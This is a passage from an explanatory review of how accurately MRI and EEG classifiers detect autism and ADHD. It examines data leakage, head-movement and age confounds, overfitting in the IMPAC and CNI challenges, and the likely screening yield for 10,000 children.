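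This is data leakage. It can happen even if the researchers estimate the averages from the training participants alone, because correcting a test participant's scan still requires that person's diagnosis. A clinic could not use such a correction, since it would have to know the patient's diagnosis before running the test.

Madani and colleagues point out the risk of a leak but did not measure its effect, and they could not confirm that ComBat had been fitted only to the training participants in each round. Any leak seems to have been weak, since the support vector machine's 69% is within the 60% to 70% range they cite for strict tests on ABIDE. A leak through ComBat can't explain the 95.0% from the smaller analysis, which lists no ComBat step. It would mean that even the lower results are too high.

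*Learning Beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct scans that preserves the difference between diagnostic groups without leaking the diagnosis. The method includes the diagnosis when estimating the effects of age, sex, head movement and scan settings at each training site, but subtracts only those effects, so correcting a new person's scan does not require a diagnosis.

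### Tests on unseen sites

A stricter test keeps whole sites out of training to show whether a classifier works with a new scanner and a new group of volunteers, which is closer to what would happen in a new hospital. Besides Wang and colleagues and Fuentes and Patterson, two other teams tried this on ABIDE: Hasan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *M2LG-DG*, and Rahman, Shojaee-Mend and Hatamikia (2026) in *Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification*.

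| Study | Sites held out | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuentes and Patterson | 20, in five groups | 60.8% | 0.65 |
| Wang and colleagues | Each site in turn | 64.83% | 0.66 |
| Hasan and colleagues | New York University and Utah | 65.15% | 0.72 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 17, one at a time | 82.0% | Not given |

The figure for Fuentes and Patterson is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (66.8%) and specificity (54.9%). Those numbers give likelihood ratios of about 1.5 for a positive result and 0.6 for a negative one. For a person with a 50% chance of being autistic before the scan, a positive result would raise that chance to 60% and a negative result would lower it to 38%.

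Their main aim was to produce trustworthy probabilities. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for autism, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. Combining detailed correlations with broader network measures, age, sex and head movement improved the score from 0.256 to 0.243, with improvements at 18 of the 20 sites. Predicting 50% for everyone would score 0.25, so the original classifier was slightly worse than that and the improved one only slightly better.

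Hasan and colleagues chose their two test sites by size before training anything, so they could not pick sites where the classifier happened to do well. Its accuracy was 63.74% at New York and 66.56% at Utah. The reported sensitivities and specificities imply that 98 of the 171 people at New York were controls and 38 of the 61 at Utah were autistic. Assigning everyone at a site to its larger group would therefore have scored 57% at New York and 62% at Utah. None of the 13 rival methods they tested beat that score at Utah.

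The classifier also used age, sex and three IQ scores. The team tested how well personal data alone could identify depression, the paper's main subject, but did not run the same test for autism. That comparison would be useful because personal data alone scored highest in ADHD-200.

Wang and colleagues also found low accuracy at held-out sites, where 18 other classifiers averaged between 50.0% and 60.9%. Their own classifier's accuracy fell from 64.83% to 62.18% when they switched to a brain atlas with 200 regions, but it remained more accurate than the others.

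### Why one result is so much higher

Rahman and colleagues reported an accuracy of 82.0% in March 2026, well outside this range. This average counts every site equally, whatever its size. Carnegie Mellon had 11 people and Caltech had 15. One extra mistake at Carnegie Mellon would lower that site's accuracy by nine percentage points. Site accuracies ranged from 63.6% to 95.5%.

Small sites do not explain the high average, though. Weighting each person equally raises it to about 83%, because the classifier correctly classified 91.9% of the 172 people at New York, the largest site. Hasan and colleagues got 63.74% on 171 people from the same site. These must be largely the same people, so a difference that large has to come from the methods.

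Rahman and colleagues combined functional and structural scans with a population graph linking people by age, sex and site. The graph seems to have improved accuracy more than the structural scans did. In their ten-fold cross-validation, functional scans alone gave an accuracy of 77.4%. Adding the graph raised it to 82.6%, and then adding structural scans raised it to 84.4%. Earlier results on held-out sites also suggest that population graphs help. Two classifiers that treat each person separately averaged 63.8% and 64.7%, whereas DeepGCN, which also uses a population graph, averaged 74.2%.

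A population graph might make better use of a mixed collection by comparing each person with similar people, but it could also raise scores in ways that would not help a patient. If the graph links test participants from the same site, a prediction about one can draw on the others' scans. A hospital assessing its first child would have no other scans from its own site to use. Rahman and colleagues say they kept test participants' data out of training, but they do not explain how the graph handles a new site or how they chose settings such as the number of layers. If they chose those settings using held-out accuracy, the accuracy they report is too high.

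The paper also contains mistakes. It reports an accuracy of 84.4% with a sensitivity of 85.2% and a specificity of 87.0%, which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the other two and must lie between them. It appears to swap the numbers of autistic people and controls as well. These may be labelling errors that don't affect the 82.0% figure, but an independent team still needs to rerun the method, classifying one new person at a time with all settings fixed in advance.

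### Head movement and site

A classifier tested on sites that were not in its training data cannot score well by recognising a familiar scanner. *Radiomics vs. Deep Learning in Autism Classification Using Brain MRI* (Nalentzi, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2025) describes one study in which accuracy on ABIDE ranged from 70% to 96% depending on the site, with no correction for differences between scanners.

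Head movement is harder to rule out because it can accompany the diagnosis at every site. Movement changes the signal across much of the brain at once, which tends to strengthen correlations between nearby regions and weaken those between distant ones. Some researchers have reported a similar pattern in autism, with stronger local connections in children and weaker long-range ones in adults. If autistic participants move more than controls at most sites, a classifier that detects movement will pass a test on unseen sites without detecting anything about autism.

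Researchers handle movement during scans in different ways. In their smaller analysis, Madani and colleagues discarded images when average movement exceeded 3 mm, but they had no summary of the remaining movement. Fuentes and Patterson gave their classifier each person's average movement, age and sex as inputs. Including movement may improve the classifier's probabilities, but it also lets the classifier use movement as evidence of autism. They do not report how well movement, age and sex alone predict autism, which would show how much the brain data add.

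Subtracting the effect of movement helps only if the estimate is right for each site. Wang and colleagues show mathematically what goes wrong when researchers apply one correction to every site:

false difference = (actual effect at the site − assumed effect) × difference in movement between the groups

For example, suppose each unit of movement raises a correlation by 0.10 at one site, but the shared correction subtracts only 0.06. If autistic people there move one unit more than controls, the correction leaves a difference of 0.04 that looks like a feature of autism. The same applies to age or any other characteristic that differs between the groups. Estimating the effect separately at each training site solves the problem for those sites. For a new site, the correction has to be based on estimates from other sites, so some of the false difference can return.

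### What maps of important regions show

Many papers include a map of the brain regions that most affected the classifier's output. One way to make one is to calculate how much the output would change if each input changed slightly, then add up the results by region. In *Beyond Anatomy*, the posterior cingulate cortex scored 14.2% and the precuneus 11.8%. Both belong to the default mode network, a group of regions that are more active when people are resting or thinking about themselves. Autism researchers have long studied this network.

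The map shows that the classifier relied on signals from those regions, but not that the regions differ in autism, let alone cause it. A classifier that had learned to detect head movement would also produce a map, which might well highlight the same regions. The map also comes from the network with 73.3% accuracy, so it does not explain how the other five reached 95.0%.

Agreement with earlier research is little reason to trust a map, because researchers have linked autism to the hippocampus, basal ganglia, cerebellum, thalamus and several large brain networks, so most maps will match some earlier finding. Chen, who made maps from structural scans, warns that they are blurry and can change when the same neural network is retrained. Some methods produce plausible maps that depend little on what the neural network learned.

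Researchers can test a map by retraining the network several times to see whether the same regions appear, or by removing those regions to see whether accuracy falls. They can also train on shuffled diagnoses and check that the map changes. Madani and colleagues report no such checks, but Wang and colleagues looked for connections that differed between autistic people and controls in the same direction across training sites. The strongest involved the thalamus, the basal ganglia and parts of the cortex. A pattern that recurs across sites is less likely to come from one scanner, although a shared confound such as movement could still produce it.

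### Pooled results from many studies

*Accuracy of Machine Learning Algorithms for the Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a 2019 meta-analysis, pooled 12 results from structural MRI, which should reduce the influence of any one lucky result. It found a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 84%, which would give a positive result a likelihood ratio of about 5.

The largest study in the pool, with 734 people, had very different results, with a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 64%, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Half of the 12 results came from groups of fewer than 60 people. When results vary this much, the usual pooling methods give small studies much more weight than their sample sizes alone would justify. Small studies are also more likely to be published when their results are good. Among the functional MRI results, the largest study, with 1,035 people, had a sensitivity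 of 74% and a specificity of 63%, while one with 283 people had 90% and 88%.

Pooling studies can't correct a problem that most of them share. Nalentzi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies from 2011 to 2025, which reported accuracies as high as 98.2%, and found a persistent lack of external validation. Many of the studies used ABIDE, so their participants overlap, and treating the studies as independent makes the pooled result look more certain than it is.

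The choice of participants is another source of bias. *The diagnosis of ASD with MRI* (Schielen, Pilmeyer and colleagues, 2024) included only studies that compared autistic people with healthy controls. Standard checklists for diagnostic research count this design as a risk of bias. Even a perfect meta-analysis of such studies would not show how accurate a scan is in a clinic.

### The case that the signal is real

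There is good evidence that ABIDE scans contain some information about who has an autism diagnosis. Fuentes and Patterson found an AUC of 0.647 at unseen sites. With 860 people, the margin of error is about 0.04 either way, so this is clearly better than guessing. In the tests by Hasan and colleagues, all 14 classifiers had an AUC above 0.60 at both New York and Utah, and 12 of them used only functional scans. Luck or the quirks of one scanner are unlikely to explain this, but movement, age and IQ could.

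Fuentes and Patterson argue that we should expect a modest AUC if autism involves many small differences that vary from person to person. On this view, no single pattern of connections will identify everyone with autism. If Frith is right that the diagnosis covers more than one condition, a classifier might do better on narrower groups. But individual variation could explain almost any weak result, so this explanation needs a separate test, such as whether a classifier can reliably identify one subgroup at new sites.

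Researchers who think the technology is improving point to newer networks that combine several kinds of data. *M3ASD* (2025), which combines several atlases, reports 83.21% accuracy on ABIDE I, compared with 60% to 75% for nine other methods. For structural scans, *Unraveling the Autism Spectrum Heterogeneity* (2026) cites accuracies below 60% for older methods and roughly 70% to 90% for deep networks. Rahman and colleagues' method also outperformed the earlier methods at 12 of 17 held-out sites.

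Some of this improvement may come from tuning. In the *M3ASD* paper, accuracy ranged from 63% to 80% depending on two settings. When settings matter this much, researchers need to choose them using only the training data. Chen's design does this by holding out whole sites for testing and choosing the settings within the remaining sites.

Progress is also much less obvious between large samples. The 1,035-person study in the 2019 meta-analysis, published in 2018, had a sensitivity and specificity that correspond to an accuracy of about 68%. Eight years later, Madani and colleagues' support vector machine reached 69% on a sample of the same size from the same collection. *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (Dong, Batalle and Deprez, 2025) compared five leading types of classifier on ABIDE under one set of rules. According to Rahman and colleagues,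 a graph network in that comparison reached 71.3% by combining functional scans, structural scans and personal data.

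## A blind test of autism classifiers in 2018

Most researchers who report an accuracy on ABIDE test their own classifiers, so they can adjust them and retest if the result is disappointing. In 2018 a group of mostly French institutions, including the Institut Pasteur and the Robert Debré Hospital in Paris, organised IMPAC, a competition in which competitors could not run the final test themselves. *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge* (Traut, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition and what the organisers learned from it.

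### How the organisers hid the data

The organisers combined both releases of ABIDE with unpublished scans from Robert Debré, which gave them 2,117 people. They released the data of 1,150 (549 autistic people and 601 controls) and kept back the other 967 (398 and 569). Competitors received the thickness, area and volume of brain regions from the structural scans, and the signal over time in each region from the resting-state scans, but not the images themselves. They also got a "starting kit", a simple working classifier that they could improve.

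Competitors in IMPAC submitted code instead of predictions. A server trained each program on the public data and reported its cross-validation score. When the competition closed, each competitor chose one program, and the server scored it on the hidden participants. Competitors had neither the scans nor the diagnoses of these participants, whereas teams in ADHD-200 had the test scans and lacked only the diagnoses.

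The competition ran from 1 May to 1 July and drew 146 challengers, and 61 teams made 589 submissions. The top ten won prizes ranging from €3,000 for first place to €500, according to the website of the Paris-Saclay Center for Data Science, one of the organisers.

Most of the hidden set came from ABIDE, whose scans and diagnoses anyone can download, and from much the same sites as the public set. The exception was a group of 247 participants from the Robert Debré hospital, but the organisers noticed afterwards that 56 of them were also in ABIDE. They removed the duplicates and recalculated the results, which left 191 people from a hospital that was new to the classifiers. Its scanner also had half the magnetic field strength of the others.

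### An AUC of 0.80, then 0.72

The organisers combined the ten best entries into one classifier to see how well autism could be detected from the scans. They later tested it on 628 people from EU-AIMS, a European autism research project.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden participants, using scans, age and sex | 0.80 |
| Hidden participants, functional scans only | 0.79 |
| Hidden participants, structural scans only | 0.66 |
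| EU-AIMS participants | 0.72 |

An AUC of 0.80 is clearly better than the 0.65 to 0.72 that other researchers got when they held out whole ABIDE sites. It corresponds to an accuracy of about 72% if the two groups are equally large and the classifier's scores follow a bell curve in each. The classifiers' median AUC was no lower for people from the unfamiliar hospital, Robert Debré (0.81), than for the other hidden participants (0.77).

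On EU-AIMS the AUC corresponds to an accuracy of about 66%. With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Traut and colleagues suspect that IQ differences explain it, because average IQ in EU-AIMS was about nine points lower than in the hidden set for controls and six points lower for autistic participants. A small part of the drop may come from the organisers choosing the ten entries that scored best on the hidden set, since the 0.80 then includes some luck.

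### Why the best public scores did not last

Over the two months, competitors raised their scores on the public data, but their scores on the hidden data did not improve comparably. Final entries with a public AUC between 0.6 and 0.8 did about as well on the hidden data, while those with a public AUC above 0.8 did worse on the hidden data than on the public data.

This is overfitting. Cross-validation did not prevent it, because people can still run a classifier hundreds of times and keep the best version. Suppose a team tries 100 versions, all with a true AUC of 0.75, and chance shifts each measured score by about 0.02 in either direction. If those shifts are independent, the best version will typically score about 0.80. The team will think it has made progress, but the chosen version will score about 0.75 on new people.

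IMPAC's competitors overfitted even though the prizes depended on the hidden score, which gave them no reason to want an inflated public one. A researcher who has only ABIDE and hopes to publish has a stronger incentive to keep whichever version of a model scores best, and has no hidden set on which to check it for overfitting.

Deep networks, including graph networks, overfitted most, because complex networks easily overfit a sample of about a thousand people. They also require more design decisions, such as the number of layers and when to stop training, and each decision is another chance to fit the public data. Most of the ten winning entries used logistic regression or a linear support vector machine. All ten described each person's connectivity by how it differed from the group's average pattern, and seven used several brain atlases.

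The best entry did only slightly better than the organisers' starting kit did with a more detailed brain atlas. The organisers had built the kit on an atlas with 39 regions, to save computing time, and it reached an AUC of 0.716 on the hidden participants. When they switched to an atlas with 249 regions and changed nothing else, it reached 0.790, compared with 0.799 for the best entry.

Other attempts suggest a similar limit on accuracy. In a competition on the data science platform Kaggle, 20 teams tried to identify autism from structural scans, and the winner was right 70% of the time, according to *Comparative study of machine learning and deep learning methods on ASD classification* (2022). In *Towards 3D Deep Learning for neuropsychiatry*, Garcia and Kelly (2022) trained deep networks on minimally processed structural scans so that the networks could find their own features. The networks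 only matched the 65% to 70% accuracy that Garcia and Kelly considered typical of earlier work.

### Whether more scans would help

Traut and colleagues conclude that MRI is "a powerful and reliable method to study ASD" (autism spectrum disorder), and they compare it with genetics. A genetic score from a study of about 13,000 autistic people and 23,000 controls explains roughly 1% of the variation in people's underlying risk of autism. An AUC of 0.80, which came from a far smaller sample, corresponds to 19% by the same measure. The team acknowledges that the genetic study covered a wider range of intellectual ability, which makes the comparison less direct.

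They also found that accuracy rose steadily as they trained the ten entries on more people, and was still rising when they used the full public set. Extending the curve, they project an AUC of 0.83 with 10,000 people. Since accuracy kept rising even as they mixed sites with different recruitment policies, they argue that the main obstacle is sample size, not the differences among autistic people.

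*Generalizability and reproducibility of functional connectivity in autism* gives this some support. In that study, connectivity features that predicted autism generalised poorly between sites, and only large samples gave consistent results.

But even with nearly nine times as many people, the AUC is projected to rise by only 0.03, or the accuracy from about 72% to 75%. Traut and colleagues expect 10,000 people to be enough to reach the maximum performance for a simple comparison of autistic people with controls. If they are right, more scans of the same kind won't remove most of the remaining errors, which must have other causes, such as real overlap between the groups or inconsistent diagnoses.

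Differences among autistic people could be part of that cause. In 2026, researchers at the Italian Institute of Technology reported finding two subtypes of autism in brain scans, one with unusually weak connections and one with unusually strong ones. Together, the two subtypes made up about 25% of the autistic people in the study, according to the institute's *Brain Scans Reveal Two Distinct Subtypes of Autism With Different Underlying Biology*. A classifier that looks for one pattern in everyone would partly average out these opposite differences, however many people it trained on.

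### Whether the scans gave away age and sex

The organisers tried to balance age and sex when they divided the data, but the groups in the hidden set still differed.

| | Public set | Hidden set | EU-AIMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age, controls | 16.9 | 20.6 | 17.0 |
| Average age, autistic participants | 17.2 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| Female, controls | 25% | 32% | 35% |
| Female, autistic participants | 14% | 12% | 27% |

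In the hidden test set, controls were on average six years older than autistic participants. Traut and colleagues found that adding age and sex to the classifier's inputs raised the AUC only from 0.79 to 0.80. The classifier could still have benefited from the age gap, because the scans may contain information about age. Traut and colleagues did not report a test of this, so it is an inference from the ages they published.

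The two groups in the public training set had nearly the same average age, so the classifiers were unlikely to learn youth itself as a sign of autism. But they could have learned something associated with youth, such as traces of head movement, since children tend to move more in a scanner than adults do. In the hidden set, the autistic participants were younger than the comparison group, so those traces would separate the groups better than if their ages had matched.

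The fall to 0.72 on EU-AIMS, where the ages matched, fits the age and IQ explanations equally well, and new scanners could also have contributed. The good result at Robert Debré does not show which explanation is right either. At least some of the older controls must have come from that hospital, because the oldest hidden control was 70.8 and ABIDE's oldest participant was 64. The organisers could test the age explanation by recalculating the AUC among, say, 10- to 15-year-olds only, or by checking whether the classifier gives younger controls a higher probability of autism than older ones.

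Sex is a simpler shortcut, because the sexes were unevenly divided in the public set too. A rule that ranks every male as more likely to be autistic than every female has an AUC of 0.60 on the hidden participants, compared with 0.66 for the structural scans. Male brains are larger on average, so sex can be inferred fairly well from measurements of volume and area, but a clinic already knows a patient's sex without a scan.

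### Screening 10,000 children

Traut and colleagues give two examples of how a service could set the cut-off. A loose setting, for screening, flags 88.9% of autistic people and 50% of controls. A strict setting, for confirming a suspected diagnosis, flags 25.4% of autistic people and 3% of controls. The table applies both settings to 10,000 children, of whom 1 in 31 is autistic, the CDC's estimate for the United States.

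| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children flagged, of 323 | 287 | 82 |
| Autistic children missed | 36 | 241 |
| Other children flagged, of 9,677 | 4,839 | 290 |
| Share of flagged children who are autistic | 5.6% | 22% |

The loose setting flags more than half of the children. A positive result raises a child's probability of being autistic only from 3.2% to 5.6%, which gives little reason to worry a family. An assessment takes an average of 11.5 hours of professional time in the English services that Kurmashev and Karaieva describe. At that rate, assessing all 5,126 flagged children would take about 59,000 hours.

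The strict setting produces far fewer false alarms but misses three in four autistic children. Its results resemble those of the M-CHAT, a questionnaire that needs no scanner. In routine care, the M-CHAT caught 38.8% of autistic toddlers, and 14.6% of the toddlers it flagged were autistic. The comparison is rough because the M-CHAT figures come from ordinary clinics and the MRI figures from research volunteers, most of them well past the age at which screening would be useful.

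The scan would probably do worse in new places. If its AUC fell to 0.72, the sensitivity of the strict setting would drop to about 15%, and it would find 47 autistic children with the same 290 false alarms. Even if scanning 10,000 people raised the AUC to the projected 0.83, the strict setting would find only about 96 autistic children, compared with 82 now. These estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve, which closely reproduces the published results at both settings.

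These calculations also assume that every child without autism resembles the controls, who were mostly typically developing volunteers. Some of the 9,677 children in a real population would have ADHD, language disorders, anxiety or intellectual disability, and a classifier may flag these children more often. Few researchers test for this. According to *Multiclass classification of Autism Spectrum Disorder, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder*, most studies try to distinguish a single condition from typical development.

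### A Japanese classifier and other diagnoses

A Japanese group applied its autism classifier to people with other diagnoses. Itahashi, Yamashita and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages*, trained it on resting-state scans of 180 autistic adults and 550 controls in Japan. They divided the brain into 379 regions, which gives 71,631 connections per person, and used a form of logistic regression called LASSO. LASSO penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, so the classifier uses only a small subset of the connections. The team trained 100 such classifiers on different parts of the data and averaged their outputs to get the final probability.

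The Japanese team trained mostly on data from outside ABIDE, which was a strength because the team could then use ABIDE as an external test. A meta-analysis the team cites found that 93% of autism classification studies used ABIDE.

| People tested | Autistic people and controls | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese adults, cross-validation | 180 and 550 | 76% | 0.84 |
| New Japanese adults | 22 and 38 | 78% | 0.81 |
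| US and Belgian adults (ABIDE) | 54 and 67 | 62% | 0.70 |
| Adolescents | 121 and 132 | 66% | 0.71 |
| Children under 12 | 119 and 202 | 61% | 0.66 |

The classifier had trained only on adults, but its AUC was better than chance in every group, including children. This is good evidence that the scans contain some lasting information related to the diagnosis. However, the results in children are weak for clinical use. Labeling all 321 children as controls would have been correct 63% of the time, slightly more often than the classifier was. The test on new Japanese adults was less independent than the others because they all came from Showa University, which had also supplied many of the autistic adults in the training set.

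The outside results may also be somewhat too high. Before testing, the researchers used ComBat to correct the new scans for differences between scanners. They gave it each person's diagnosis, which can leak the diagnosis into the corrected data. Without ComBat, the AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 for the Japanese adults and from 0.70 to 0.64 for the US and Belgian adults. The leak probably accounts for only part of that drop, because some of it must come from the uncorrected scanner differences.

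The classifier labelled 56% of people with schizophrenia and 33% of people with depression as autistic, compared with 25% of the Japanese controls. Its sensitivity for autism was 76%. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3 (0.76 ÷ 0.25) for distinguishing an autistic adult from a typical one. For distinguishing autism from schizophrenia, the ratio is about 1.4 (0.76 ÷ 0.56), so a positive result does little to help a psychiatrist decide between the two.

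The published version of the study, *Generalizable and transportable resting-state neural signatures characterized by functional networks* (Itahashi, Yamashita and colleagues, 2024), added people with ADHD and found that they too resembled autistic people on the classifier's scale. The researchers see this as a way to study what the conditions share biologically, and it may be useful for that. As a diagnostic tool, the classifier would have trouble telling whether a child has autism, ADHD or both, which is one of the most common questions in a child development clinic.

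### From ADHD to autism

Between 30% and 80% of autistic people also meet the criteria for ADHD, according to estimates in *Neurodevelopmental heterogeneity and computational approaches for understanding autism*. In 2019 the organisers of the Connectomics in NeuroImaging (CNI) challenge asked teams to train a classifier on children with ADHD, then tested it, without retraining, on autistic children who also met the criteria for ADHD. If it had learned something general about ADHD in the brain, it should recognise these children too.

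*Neuropsychiatric Disease Classification Using Functional Connectomics* (Schirmer, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the test. All 340 children were aged 8 to 12, and the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore scanned them on the same model of scanner, which removed most site effects. Teams received data from 100 children with ADHD and 100 controls to train their programs, and from another 20 of each to check them. The organisers ran the finished programs on two hidden groups of 25 patients and 25 controls each, so guessing would be right half the time.

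| Entry | Accuracy on the released check set | Hidden ADHD test | Hidden autism test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeInternational | 75% | 50% | 45% |
| HSE | 53% | 55% | 53% |
| ShefML, one classifier | 73% | 53% | 45% |
| ShefML, five classifiers voting | 83% | 55% | 43% |
| YaleIPAG | 68% | 68% | 53% |

The entry that scored highest on the released children, at 83%, scored close to chance on the hidden ones. This is the same overfitting as in IMPAC, made worse by a much smaller sample. Yale's entry kept its accuracy on the ADHD test, although with 50 children the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. It was a deep network, so deep networks do not always overfit. The Yale team had first narrowed the data to 22 brain regions whose connections differed consistently between the groups, which left less noise for the network to learn from.

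No entry did meaningfully better than guessing on the autistic children. Schirmer and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have overfitted, or that ADHD may look different in the brains of autistic children. The results don't show which explanation is right, because four of the five entries had not learned to recognise ADHD.

IQ may also have distorted the results. The organisers describe the groups as matched, but in the training set the average IQ was 109 for children with ADHD and 115 for controls, a gap that chance does not easily explain in groups of 100. In the autism test, the autistic children had the higher average, 116 compared with 108 for controls. A classifier that had learned to detect signs of lower IQ would therefore tend to label the controls rather than the autistic children, and all the entries except Yale's gave controls the higher probabilities.

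Later work has not done much better. *mSPD-NN*, a neural network for analysing connectivity, helped select the features for a classifier that reached 62% accuracy and an AUC of 0.60 for ADHD on the challenge data. This still beat all but one of the original entries.

### Who was missing from the scans

About 80% of ABIDE's participants were male, and 97% had an IQ above 80. IMPAC's hidden set contained 351 autistic men and boys but only 47 autistic women and girls. The main article on IMPAC doesn't report accuracy separately for the two sexes, which could differ widely. At the strict setting, the classifier detected about 101 of the 398 autistic participants, which could mean, for example, 99 of the males (28%) and 2 of the females (4%). With only 47 females, a separate figure for them would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

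The article describes the participants' age, sex and IQ but not their ethnicity. The Japanese study comes closest to a comparison between populations, with an AUC of 0.81 in new Japanese adults and 0.70 in US and Belgian adults. The difference cannot be attributed to ethnicity alone, because the scanners, recruitment and perhaps clinicians' diagnostic habits also differed. A fair test would need enough people of several ethnic backgrounds from the same clinics to report sensitivity and specificity for each group.

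There is almost no evidence on how well these classifiers work for people with intellectual disability. The CNI challenge included none, since every child's IQ was in or above the normal range. Such people are missing partly because a scan requires them to follow instructions and lie still in a loud, narrow scanner for several minutes. Yet children with intellectual disability are often the hardest to assess from behaviour, particularly if they don't speak, so an objective test could help them most. A classifier trained on almost nobody like them might mistake the effects of intellectual disability for autism, or miss autism in a brain that also differs in other ways.

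## EEG classifiers whose test data overlap with their training data

Many papers report that software can identify ADHD from an EEG with more than 90% accuracy. A large share use the same public recordings of 61 children with ADHD and 60 without, made at Roozbeh Hospital in Tehran. *Classification of ADHD and Healthy Children Using Multi-Band and Spatial Features* (2025) reports 99.2% accuracy on these recordings. In many EEG studies, however, the classifier was trained on other parts of the test children's recordings.

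The children, aged 7 to 12, looked at cartoon images and counted the characters in each one, according to *Topological Feature Search Method for Multichannel EEG* (2024). The next image appeared once a child had answered, so slower children have longer recordings. The recordings ranged from 50 seconds, for a control, to 285 seconds, for a child with ADHD.

The two groups are similar in age and sex, but the controls came from two schools, while the children with ADHD came from a psychiatric clinic and had taken the stimulant Ritalin for six months. Even a classifier that did well on a flawlessly designed test using these recordings might be detecting the effects of the drug.

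### How the same child gets into both sets

A neural network usually needs thousands of examples, so researchers treat each segment of a recording as a separate example and label it with the child's diagnosis. If each of the 121 children has 60 segments, there are 7,260 examples. A random 80/20 split then puts an average of 48 segments per child in the training set and 12 in the test set. The chance that all 60 of a child's segments end up in the test set is 0.2⁶⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴², so practically every child in the test set is also in the training set.

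This overlap matters because EEG segments from one person resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. They share that person's brain rhythms, the fit of the cap and the quality of each electrode's contact that day. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise each child and attach the right diagnosis without learning anything about ADHD.

Such a classifier could even "predict" labels that mean nothing. Suppose researchers tossed a coin for each child and labelled the child A or B. Nobody could predict a new child's label more than half the time. But if a classifier recognises the child in a share r of the test segments and guesses on the rest, then:

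accuracy = r + (1 − r) ÷ 2

A classifier that recognises the child 91% of the time, and otherwise guesses between two diagnoses with even odds, would give the correct diagnosis about 95.5% of the time. Cross-validation gives the same inflated result if it also assigns EEG segments to folds at random.

Overlapping segments make the problem worse. Researchers often use two-second segments that start one second apart, so each segment shares half its signal with the one before and half with the one after. After a random 80/20 split, about 96% of test segments have at least one of these neighbours in the training set, and 64% have both, so the classifier has trained on every moment of those segments.

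### The same recordings split both ways

Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, measured the effect using the Tehran recordings. Aggul tested a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on two-second segments. The first test split the segments at random between the training and test sets, and the second kept all of each child's segments in the same set. Aggul repeated the comparison with recordings from 149 adults with and without Parkinson's disease.

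Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) had already made this comparison for Alzheimer's disease and epileptic seizures in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, using two unmodified neural network designs from published studies. The Aggul figures are balanced accuracies, while the Brookshire figures are plain accuracies.

| Study | Task | Segments split at random | People kept apart |
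|---|---|---|---|
| Aggul | ADHD | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Aggul | Parkinson's disease | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| Brookshire and colleagues | Alzheimer's disease | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Brookshire and colleagues | Epileptic seizures | 79.1% | 65.1% |

The Alzheimer's classifier's accuracy on new people could be explained by chance, even though the patients were on average ten years older than the comparison group, which should have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

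Accuracy fell least for the classifier that detected when a person was having a seizure. Everyone in its data had epilepsy, so recognising the person would not reveal whether a seizure was happening. This supports the explanation that the other classifiers were recognising people.

Brookshire and colleagues also surveyed 63 papers that used deep learning to detect brain disorders from EEG. Only 17 (27%) clearly kept each person's data on one side of the train-test split. Of the 12 papers on ADHD, 4 did so, 7 split the data by segment and 1 was unclear. These counts may overstate the problem somewhat, because the survey assumed that a paper had split by segment if it described cutting recordings into segments but didn't mention keeping each person's segments together.

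### How papers on the Tehran recordings split their data

In *A Multi-Branch EEGNet–Transformer Hybrid Network for Automated ADHD Screening from Multichannel EEG*, Wajid reports 92.2% accuracy and states that the data were split by segment. Wajid warns that this can put data from the same person in both the training and test sets, and proposes testing on new people as a next step.

Alsharif, Al-Adhaileh and Al-Yaari (2024), in *Diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder*, cut the Tehran recordings into two-second segments that overlapped by half, and their best classifier reached 95.59% accuracy. They report an 80:20 split and describe the test data as "new unseen data", but do not say whether they kept all of each child's segments on the same side of the split. Aggul's deliberately leaky test happened to produce the same accuracy, so leakage alone can account for a score this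 high.

Taher, Jarjees and Hasan (2025), in *Developing an Interpretable EEG-Based Model for ADHD Diagnosis in Children*, randomly split 3,330 EEG segments into 70% for training and 30% for testing. Their random forest classified 95.7% of the test segments correctly. They do not say whether they kept each child's segments together, but their results suggest that they did not. The reported percentages match a test set of 999 segments, which is exactly 30% of 3,330. If they had assigned whole children to training or testing, the test set would be unlikely to total exactly 999 segments, because the children's recordings differ in length.

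*Classification of ADHD and Healthy Children Using Multi-Band and Spatial Features* reports an average accuracy of 99.2% across rounds of cross-validation, with a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points. If there were five rounds, each would test about 24 children, and one misclassified child would lower that round's accuracy by about four points. The small variation suggests that the researchers calculated accuracy per EEG segment instead of per child, but it does not show whether they split the data by segment or by child.

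*Achieving Reproducibility in EEG-Based Machine Learning* (Kinahan, Saidi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that researchers publish a standard "model card" with each EEG classifier, designed to expose data leakage, scarce data and flawed model selection.

### Higher accuracy from noisier recordings

Even when no child's recordings appear in both the training and test data, a classifier may be relying on signals other than brain activity. An EEG also picks up blinks and muscle movement, and restless children produce more of both.

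García-Ponsoda, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Refining ADHD Diagnosis with EEG*, tested how much this matters in the Tehran recordings. They summarised each child's recording, or one part of it, as a single row of features, so no child could appear in both training and test sets. They compared the raw recordings with versions cleaned in three increasingly thorough ways. The lightest cleaning removed unwanted frequencies. The next also repaired stretches with abnormal bursts of signal, and the most thorough also separated the signal into sources and kept only those that looked like brain activity.

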